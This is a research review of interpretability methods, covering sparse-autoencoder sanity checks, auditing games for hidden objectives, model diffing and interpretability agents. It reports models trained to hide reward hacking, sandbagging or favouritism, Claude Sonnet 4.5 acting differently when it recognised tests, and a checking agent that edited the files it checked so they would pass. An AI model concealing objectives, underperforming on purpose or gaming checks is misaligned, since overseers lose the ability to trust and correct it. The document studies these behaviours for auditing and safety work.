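For each autoencoder, the team sampled 100 features and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write an explanation of each. They then marked certain words in a set of passages and asked the Llama model to judge, using the explanation, which passages were marked correctly. The trained and random models got similar scores, far closer to each other than to the noise control's. Standard quality measures, such as how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations, were also broadly similar.

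Sample features from the largest model suggest why. In one random version, a feature was active on the fragment "lat", in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". In another, a feature was active on "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, and the Llama model explained it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Each feature responds to a single token, the unit of text the model reads. A language model can easily predict where such a feature will be active, even from a poor explanation, if the explanation hints at the word.

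Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens,

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, but in the random ones it tended to stay low. The trained models also had some features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their explanations well. The random models did not. A group that had tried random weights on a one-layer model in 2023 had noticed much the same thing: many features for single tokens, and others that nobody could make sense of.

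The likely reason is that random layers preserve structure already present in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where z has few nonzero entries and the columns of D are the directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z,

which is a combination of new directions with the same sparse z. An autoencoder can find those directions whether or not W means anything. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in the team's small experiments these seemed to make the data sparser still. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve sparsity or create it.

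Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. As they acknowledge, this does not rule out autoencoders finding such things in trained models. They also tested only the Pythia family and used only one model to write the explanations.

Later studies have found measures that do separate trained networks from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that autoencoders on a random GPT-2 also get high explanation scores, but that their features don't recur when the autoencoder is retrained from a different starting point, whereas some features from the trained model do. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) looked at computation instead of activations. They trained autoencoders on a component's inputs and outputs so that each output feature depends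 on few input features. These connections were sparser in trained language models than in randomised ones, which suggests that training produces the sparsity.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random values, and in another the encoder weights that determine when each feature is active. A third version let the directions move during training, but never far from their random starting points. The partly random autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones:

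| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This result looks worse for autoencoders than the random transformers did, because here the network had learned something and the dictionary still didn't need to. But the third version is only partly random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so up to 36% of its squared length can come from training.

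The team's experiment with artificial data is easier to interpret, because they knew which features the autoencoders should find. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and made some features much more common than others, as in real text. Four kinds of autoencoder all explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, mostly the common ones in each case. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found a rare feature, such as one for a hidden goal.

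Scores can also fail in the opposite direction. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several scores on image data with human-labelled concepts, and one score was higher for an untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

### Two mistakes that a random network would not expose

A pattern can depend on training and still mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the meaning of BERT's neurons in the usual way, by reading the sentences that activate each one most, but they did so with several collections of text. A neuron might seem to have one simple meaning in one collection and a quite different one in another. In a made-up example, a neuron's top sentences might all report sports results in an encyclopedia and all describe weather in a set of novels.

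Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to two causes: each collection covers only a narrow part of English, and BERT places similar sentences near one another. The sentences from one collection that lie furthest along a direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a theme, whatever the direction represents. The illusion also appeared with combinations of neurons. A random network is a poor check here, because the illusion depends partly on how the trained model arranges sentences. Holding back half of the encyclopedia would not help either, so the researcher needs a different kind of text.

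Class-selective neurons led to another mistake. Image classifiers contain neurons that respond much more to one class, such as cats, than to others, and it is natural to assume that the network recognises cats by means of them. Researchers measure selectivity by

(μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_other its average for the rest. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8.

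Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos tested the assumption in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020) by adding a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises selectivity. In one network, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and nearly to zero with a loss of about two percentage points. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than two points. Increasing it lowered accuracy in every network. The selective neurons were real, in that anyone could have found them again on new images, but the networks could perform well without them. Omkar Ranadive and colleagues later found that suppressing selectivity in the first few passes through the training data harmed the finished network, while suppressing it later made little difference.

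### Which safeguard catches which mistake

Probes need another check, because a powerful probe may learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to test for this. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, such as 3 for "keys" and 1 for "cabinet", and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The network can't have learned them, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. If it predicts them nearly as well as it predicts parts of speech, its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

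| Safeguard | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random-weight control | Structure that comes from the input or the architecture | Learned structure with the wrong label |
| Control task | A probe that memorises its task | Information that the network holds but never uses |
| Held-out data | Lucky results and overfitting | Flaws common to the whole dataset |
| Second dataset | Meanings that hold only for one kind of input | By-products that occur everywhere |
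| Intervention | By-products that make no difference to behaviour | Rival explanations that predict the same effect |
| Preregistration | Claims and measures chosen to suit the results | A wrong variable, stated in advance |

These safeguards matter for hypothesis-driven work too. The sentiment probe tested one stated claim at each layer and scored well above chance, and only the comparison with random networks showed how little that meant. The BERT illusion can also mislead a researcher who starts with a hypothesis about a neuron, if she tests it on the same kind of text that suggested the hypothesis.

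A researcher with a vivid hypothesis can also mislead herself, because she knows which examples will confirm it. Suppose she believes that a feature represents deception, and she finds it active on nine of ten passages she collected about lying. If the feature is active on 5% of all text, and one passage in a thousand is about lying, then it will be active on 5,000 of 100,000 passages, and only 90 of those will be about lying. The feature may represent dialogue instead. More passages about lying would seem to confirm her hypothesis again, even if they came from a second dataset. To test it, she needs to sample from everything that activates the feature, strongly or weakly, and include passages that should activate it under a rival hypothesis, such as dialogue, but not under hers.

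Preregistration would commit her to that sample before she sees it. But it protects less here than in medicine, because an experiment on a network may take two minutes and nobody can tell whether she ran it before registering it. A prediction about text someone else will choose, or about a model she can't yet run, would be more convincing.

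## Auditing games: searching a model for an unknown objective

In an auditing game, organisers train a language model to have a hidden objective or habit, and auditors try to find it. Exploratory work is usually hard to score because nobody knows everything there was to find. Here the organisers know the answer, so they can count how often a method leads auditors to it. The auditors don't know what is wrong with the model, so they can't begin with a single hypothesis. They also can't fit their prediction to a result they have already seen, because someone else chose the answer.

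### Human auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues describe a game of this kind that they organised. The objective they planted in a language model was to exploit biases in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits such biases instead of giving better answers. The game involved 52 biases, and the organisers trained the model to conceal its objective.

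Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that even tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team. Marks and colleagues also introduced a way to search a model without looking at its activations, in which the auditor makes it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This could reveal the objective because training may have taught the model to hide it only when answering as the assistant.

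Auditors did worse in a second game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in 2025. The auditors examined five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The auditors had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests, and they classified only one of the five correctly.

Both games used very few models, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. In 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues avoided the second problem by replacing the human teams with agents, language models that use tools to work through a task on their own. An agent can start afresh any number of times. Their agents found the hidden goal in Marks's model.

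### Success rates by tool

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test for such agents. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or presenting a program that hard-codes the expected test answers as a real solution. They taught each behaviour either with chats in which the model displays it or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, and the stricter method penalised confessions directly. The combinations make 56 models.

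The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten predictions. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten described the planted behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
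|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the technique and returns all the results. Petri is an auditing program that holds long conversations based on standard scenarios. Honesty steering adds a direction to the activations that should make the model more honest. Allowing ten predictions is generous, since an agent that always listed flattery would be right about some models without investigating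 them. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing tools than for estimating how often an audit would succeed.

The best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. This helps outsiders, because *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) says they generally have no access to activations before a model's release. However, an ordinary chat service doesn't let them write half of the user's message and have the model finish it. Five tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained with documents and the milder secrecy training, but lowered it by about four percentage points for models with the stricter secrecy training.

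Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they made a large difference in one case. Some of the models are sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. In the version easiest to audit, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. The autoencoder tool lists features active on 50 generic prompts. In this case the list included features for AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared.

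The broad measurement supplied a hypothesis, and a few questions tested it. Repeating the cheap method could also have worked. With a success rate of 1 in 16, an auditor needs 36 independent runs for a 90% chance of finding the behaviour at least once, because

1 − (15/16)³⁶ ≈ 0.90.

With a rate of 8 in 16, four runs are enough. In a real audit nobody knows the answer, so someone would have to check 360 predictions in the first case and 40 in the second. These figures are rough because each rate comes from only 16 runs. Text completion and prefilling with a helper each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model, so the autoencoder wasn't the best tool even here.

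It also failed in one case even though it had found the right clue. On a model that cheats on programming tests, it listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check evidence against a hypothesis but hard to generate the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities. Some agents barely used their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Other tools misled agents. For example, models under honesty steering reported faults they didn't have.

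Some behaviours could not be found with any tool that used activations. One set of models gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Ordinary prompts would not trigger this. But when the agent had the models write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder secrecy training.

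A tool's ranking depends on how well it is built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a redesigned version of honesty steering, which in its original form was the worst tool in the table. On the document-trained models, the redesigned version found the behaviour in 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 35% to 39% for the original and 42% to 44% for an agent without steering. It performed about as well on those models as text completion with a helper.

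An audit can also fail because there was little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a preregistered check of 13 AuditBench models, seven of which passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts that should trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B did.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

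Hidden behaviours often arise in fine-tuning, further training on a smaller dataset. An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can measure what changed without guessing what the change was about. Researchers call this model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five positions:

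δⱼ = average of (hⱼ, fine-tuned − hⱼ, original)

Here hⱼ is the activations of a middle layer at position j. The team then translated δⱼ into the tokens it most resembles, and separately added a magnified δⱼ to the activations while the model wrote. One of their models had learned false facts about baking cakes. The tokens for its δⱼ included "Culinary", and when the team added the magnified δⱼ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began explaining how to bake a cake.

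In a test on 33 fine-tuned models, an agent based on GPT-5 was given these results, which came from averaging over irrelevant text, and could send five prompts to the two versions of each model. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results managed this for only 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. Both agents had more trouble with the details. The agent with the results earned one of the top two grades out of five for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

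Kocher and colleagues compare the models' outputs instead. For a context x and a token v, they compute

Δ(v, x) = score of v after fine-tuning − score of v before,

where the scores are the raw ones the model assigns to each possible next token. At each position in a set of web texts they note the tokens whose scores rose most, then count which tokens recur. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may raise "cake" slightly in every context without ever raising it enough to produce the word, so an auditor who reads only its answers would miss the change. On a model with many planted biases, one pass over the text pointed to about a third of them.

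When fine-tuning has covered several subjects, Kocher and colleagues separate them by factoring the score differences, much as Norman-Haignere and colleagues factored responses to sound. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one component contained baking words and another mostly coding words. A third, which nobody had planted as an objective, consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings in the training documents.

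Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, studied the case where an auditor can see only the models' answers. They collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and looked for differences in two ways. In one, they had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed, then grouped the descriptions. In the other, they compared how often a sparse autoencoder's features were active on the two sets of answers. They tested the resulting hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

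The two methods did about equally well. Both showed that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but only the language model's descriptions revealed that the fine-tuned model's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Both also found an undocumented change between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%. The autoencoder's description of this change was accurate but took some interpretation, because it referred to an increase in pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text.

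Both methods missed one planted behaviour. Kempf and colleagues had included a model that assumes its user is female, but they later found that it never expressed this assumption in the collected answers, so no analysis of those answers could have found it. An auditor might have found it with access to the activations, or with prompts that invite the model to comment on the user, but she would write such prompts only if she already suspected something of the kind.

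Other researchers have looked for what an existing dictionary of features can't explain. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes three planted objectives, one of which was to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The team trained a new sparse autoencoder on the part of the activations that a dictionary shared by several reference models couldn't reconstruct. Suppressing the features found this way removed the planted behaviour entirely. But the team trained the autoencoder on conversations in which the model was already pursuing its objective, so the experiment shows that the method can isolate a behaviour someone has noticed, but not whether an auditor would have noticed it.

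Nobody yet knows which kind of comparison is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that some researchers compare the two models' weights and others compare their activations, and that the two groups had never tested their methods against each other. Their published numbers can't be compared either, because one group measured how many inputs containing a secret trigger its method caught, while the other graded an agent's written description of the whole model.

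### Planted objectives may be too easy to find

Minder and colleagues see their own success as a warning, because they suspect that the traces they found are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its errors by favouring cakes even on unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of δⱼ with those of the original model. The fine-tuned model then did worse on the fine-tuning documents and, in two of the three models they tried, better on ordinary text.

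Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. One web text for every ten fine-tuning documents made a clear difference, and with equal numbers, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject. In some models the mixing also weakened the false facts, so the traces faded partly because those models had learned the facts less strongly. Training a model broadly for chat left little or no trace of this kind. An objective that arose by accident during long, varied training would probably be much harder to find than a planted one.

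The objection applies more to Minder and colleagues' method than to model diffing in general, because Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant tokens at every dilution up to two web texts per document. It also applies to AuditBench, as its developers acknowledge, and their results show how much success depends on the training recipe. Across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the milder secrecy training, but in 22.2% on models trained with example chats and the stricter secrecy training. On the harder models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

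### Agents that run many small tests

An auditing agent can think of a hypothesis, test it within minutes, and go on to the next, so it doesn't have to choose between one decisive test and one broad measurement. Each test is narrow, but a long series may cover many possibilities with little human effort. Several groups have tried to automate interpretability research in this way and have found it difficult to tell how well the agents do.

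In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Tal Haklay and colleagues gave an agent six published circuits and asked what each component does. In every round, the agent read its latest results, listed three to five hypotheses and designed new experiments, often using sentences it wrote itself. For the indirect object circuit, for example, it wrote "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether a head responds only to verbs of giving. It made about 14 tool calls per component. A simpler system received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one pass.

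Both systems often matched the published descriptions, and the agent did no better than the one-pass system. The scoring couldn't give credit for a better explanation than the published one, so this result doesn't establish whether the extra tests helped. Researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

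Claude Opus 4.1, the agent's underlying model, could recite the indirect object circuit from memory, as GPT-5 could, but it never mentioned recognising the task while it worked. To see how far the agent relied on memory, the team mixed shuffled results into its experimental results. The agent's accuracy hardly fell until the shuffled part exceeded about 70%, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that the agent used the evidence. Its steady accuracy before then could come from memory or from structure still visible through the noise.

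Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a score that needs no published answer. They swap the weights of two attention heads, and if the heads do the same job, the model's output should hardly change. A grouping scores higher, on a scale from −1 to 1, when it puts interchangeable heads together. The published grouping of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. The score can show that two heads belong together, but not that anyone has described their job correctly.

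*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a system of the same name that covers more of the research process. One agent proposes hypotheses using a database of 13,000 studies, a second runs experiments, a third checks the results, and a fourth decides what to revise. The developers gave the system the main claims of 16 recent papers to test, without the papers or their code. Human experts scored its work between 83% and 92% on four aspects, including experimental design and use of data. These scores were about 9 to 13 points above those of Claude Code, a general programming agent, and at least 31 points above those of AI Scientist, an earlier system that often failed because of practical problems such as missing software.

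These experiments tested other people's claims, so someone else had already chosen the variable. Mechanist also generates its own hypotheses, and the developers had a language model score them for novelty, impact and testability. A hypothesis can score well on all three and still be false, so the case studies are better evidence. In one, Mechanist fine-tuned a model to be careless about laboratory safety, had it answer safety questions, and kept only the answers that another model judged safe. A different model trained on those answers gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of questions with pictures, compared with 18.3% for a model trained on answers from an ordinary teacher model. This comparison makes the result fairly convincing, though it rests on three training runs per condition.

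In another case study, Mechanist reported separate "belief heads" in a small language model. If a prompt says that James wrongly believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model should give one answer when asked where the final is and another when asked where James thinks it is. Switching off one head cut accuracy on questions about James's belief from 86% to 34%. Switching off three others cut accuracy on questions about the facts from 78% to 21%, and raised accuracy on questions about James's belief to 100%. But a simpler explanation might also fit these results. The first head may copy answers from the prompt, while the other three recall facts from training. Testing a prompt with a false statement that nobody is said to believe would help distinguish the two explanations.

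Agents can also check research. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reads a paper, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and looks for signs that they generalise. They tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by agents and 10 by people. Over 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had a problem with coherence, such as a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. In the worst example, a research agent reported that its experiment "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The agent was replicating the indirect object study, so it may have remembered the conclusion and ignored its own result.

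Human reviewers found 87 problems in the 30 projects. The checking agent found 67 of these and 51 others, and took much less time than the 2.2 hours people needed on average. When Bai and colleagues prevented it from running code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%. The comparison probably overstates the agent's performance, because a problem counted if any of its three runs found it, while only one person reviewed each project. The reviewers were also among the paper's authors. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, even though its instructions forbade this.

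### Pragmatic interpretability and its critics

Nanda thinks research projects in general need an answer that researchers can score. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he says that his team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, and that he learned little from it. The team made more progress once it asked what the autoencoders could be used for. Like Peng and colleagues, he considers autoencoders better suited to discovery than to detecting known concepts. He now wants each project to have a proxy task, an objective test that researchers can run today and that has some bearing on a problem that matters. He argues that it's very easy to fool yourself in research, and that such a task shows whether a finding is both true and useful.

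Nanda's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly in misalignment tests because it could tell it was being tested. Researchers took the difference in activations between prompts that describe a test and prompts that describe a real conversation, and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so they could measure its behaviour again. Nanda says that ambitious reverse engineering contributed nothing to this.

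Nanda thinks a researcher can start without a hypothesis in a promising area, such as the odd things Gemini 3 did during its training, and follow whatever looks interesting. But after about two weeks, he thinks she should find an objective task that confirms she has learned something, or else change her approach or her subject. His own work on Othello would easily have met this standard.

A defender of open-ended reverse engineering can reply that the Sonnet example begins with a known concept. The researchers already suspected that the model recognised tests, so they could write the two kinds of prompt. A proxy task has the same limitation, because someone has to know what success looks like. Auditing games partly avoid this by keeping the answer from the auditors, but the organisers still have to think of it, and they can plant only behaviours they know how to train.

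A defender can also point out that finding planted behaviours is a weak basis for declaring a model safe. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of hiding a dangerous objective, and an audit detects such an objective with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining probability is

0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9].

This is 4.5% with d = 0.58, the rate of the best tool in AuditBench, and 8% with d = 0.22, the average on the hardest models. Both figures assume that a real objective would be as easy to find as a planted one. A nearly complete account of the model's mechanisms could in principle rule out a hidden objective without that assumption.

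Nanda considers that goal too narrow a reason for doing interpretability, and the evidence so far suggests that researchers are unlikely to reach it soon. They still don't have a complete account of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, and Méloux and colleagues found thousands of equally valid explanations for networks with only a few neurons. However, reverse engineering can be tested objectively. Wu and colleagues scored their explanation of group multiplication by the accuracy it let them guarantee and the computation they needed to prove it, which is as objective a test as any audit. They could do this because their networks had one small, fully specified task, and nobody has a comparable test for an explanation of a large language model.
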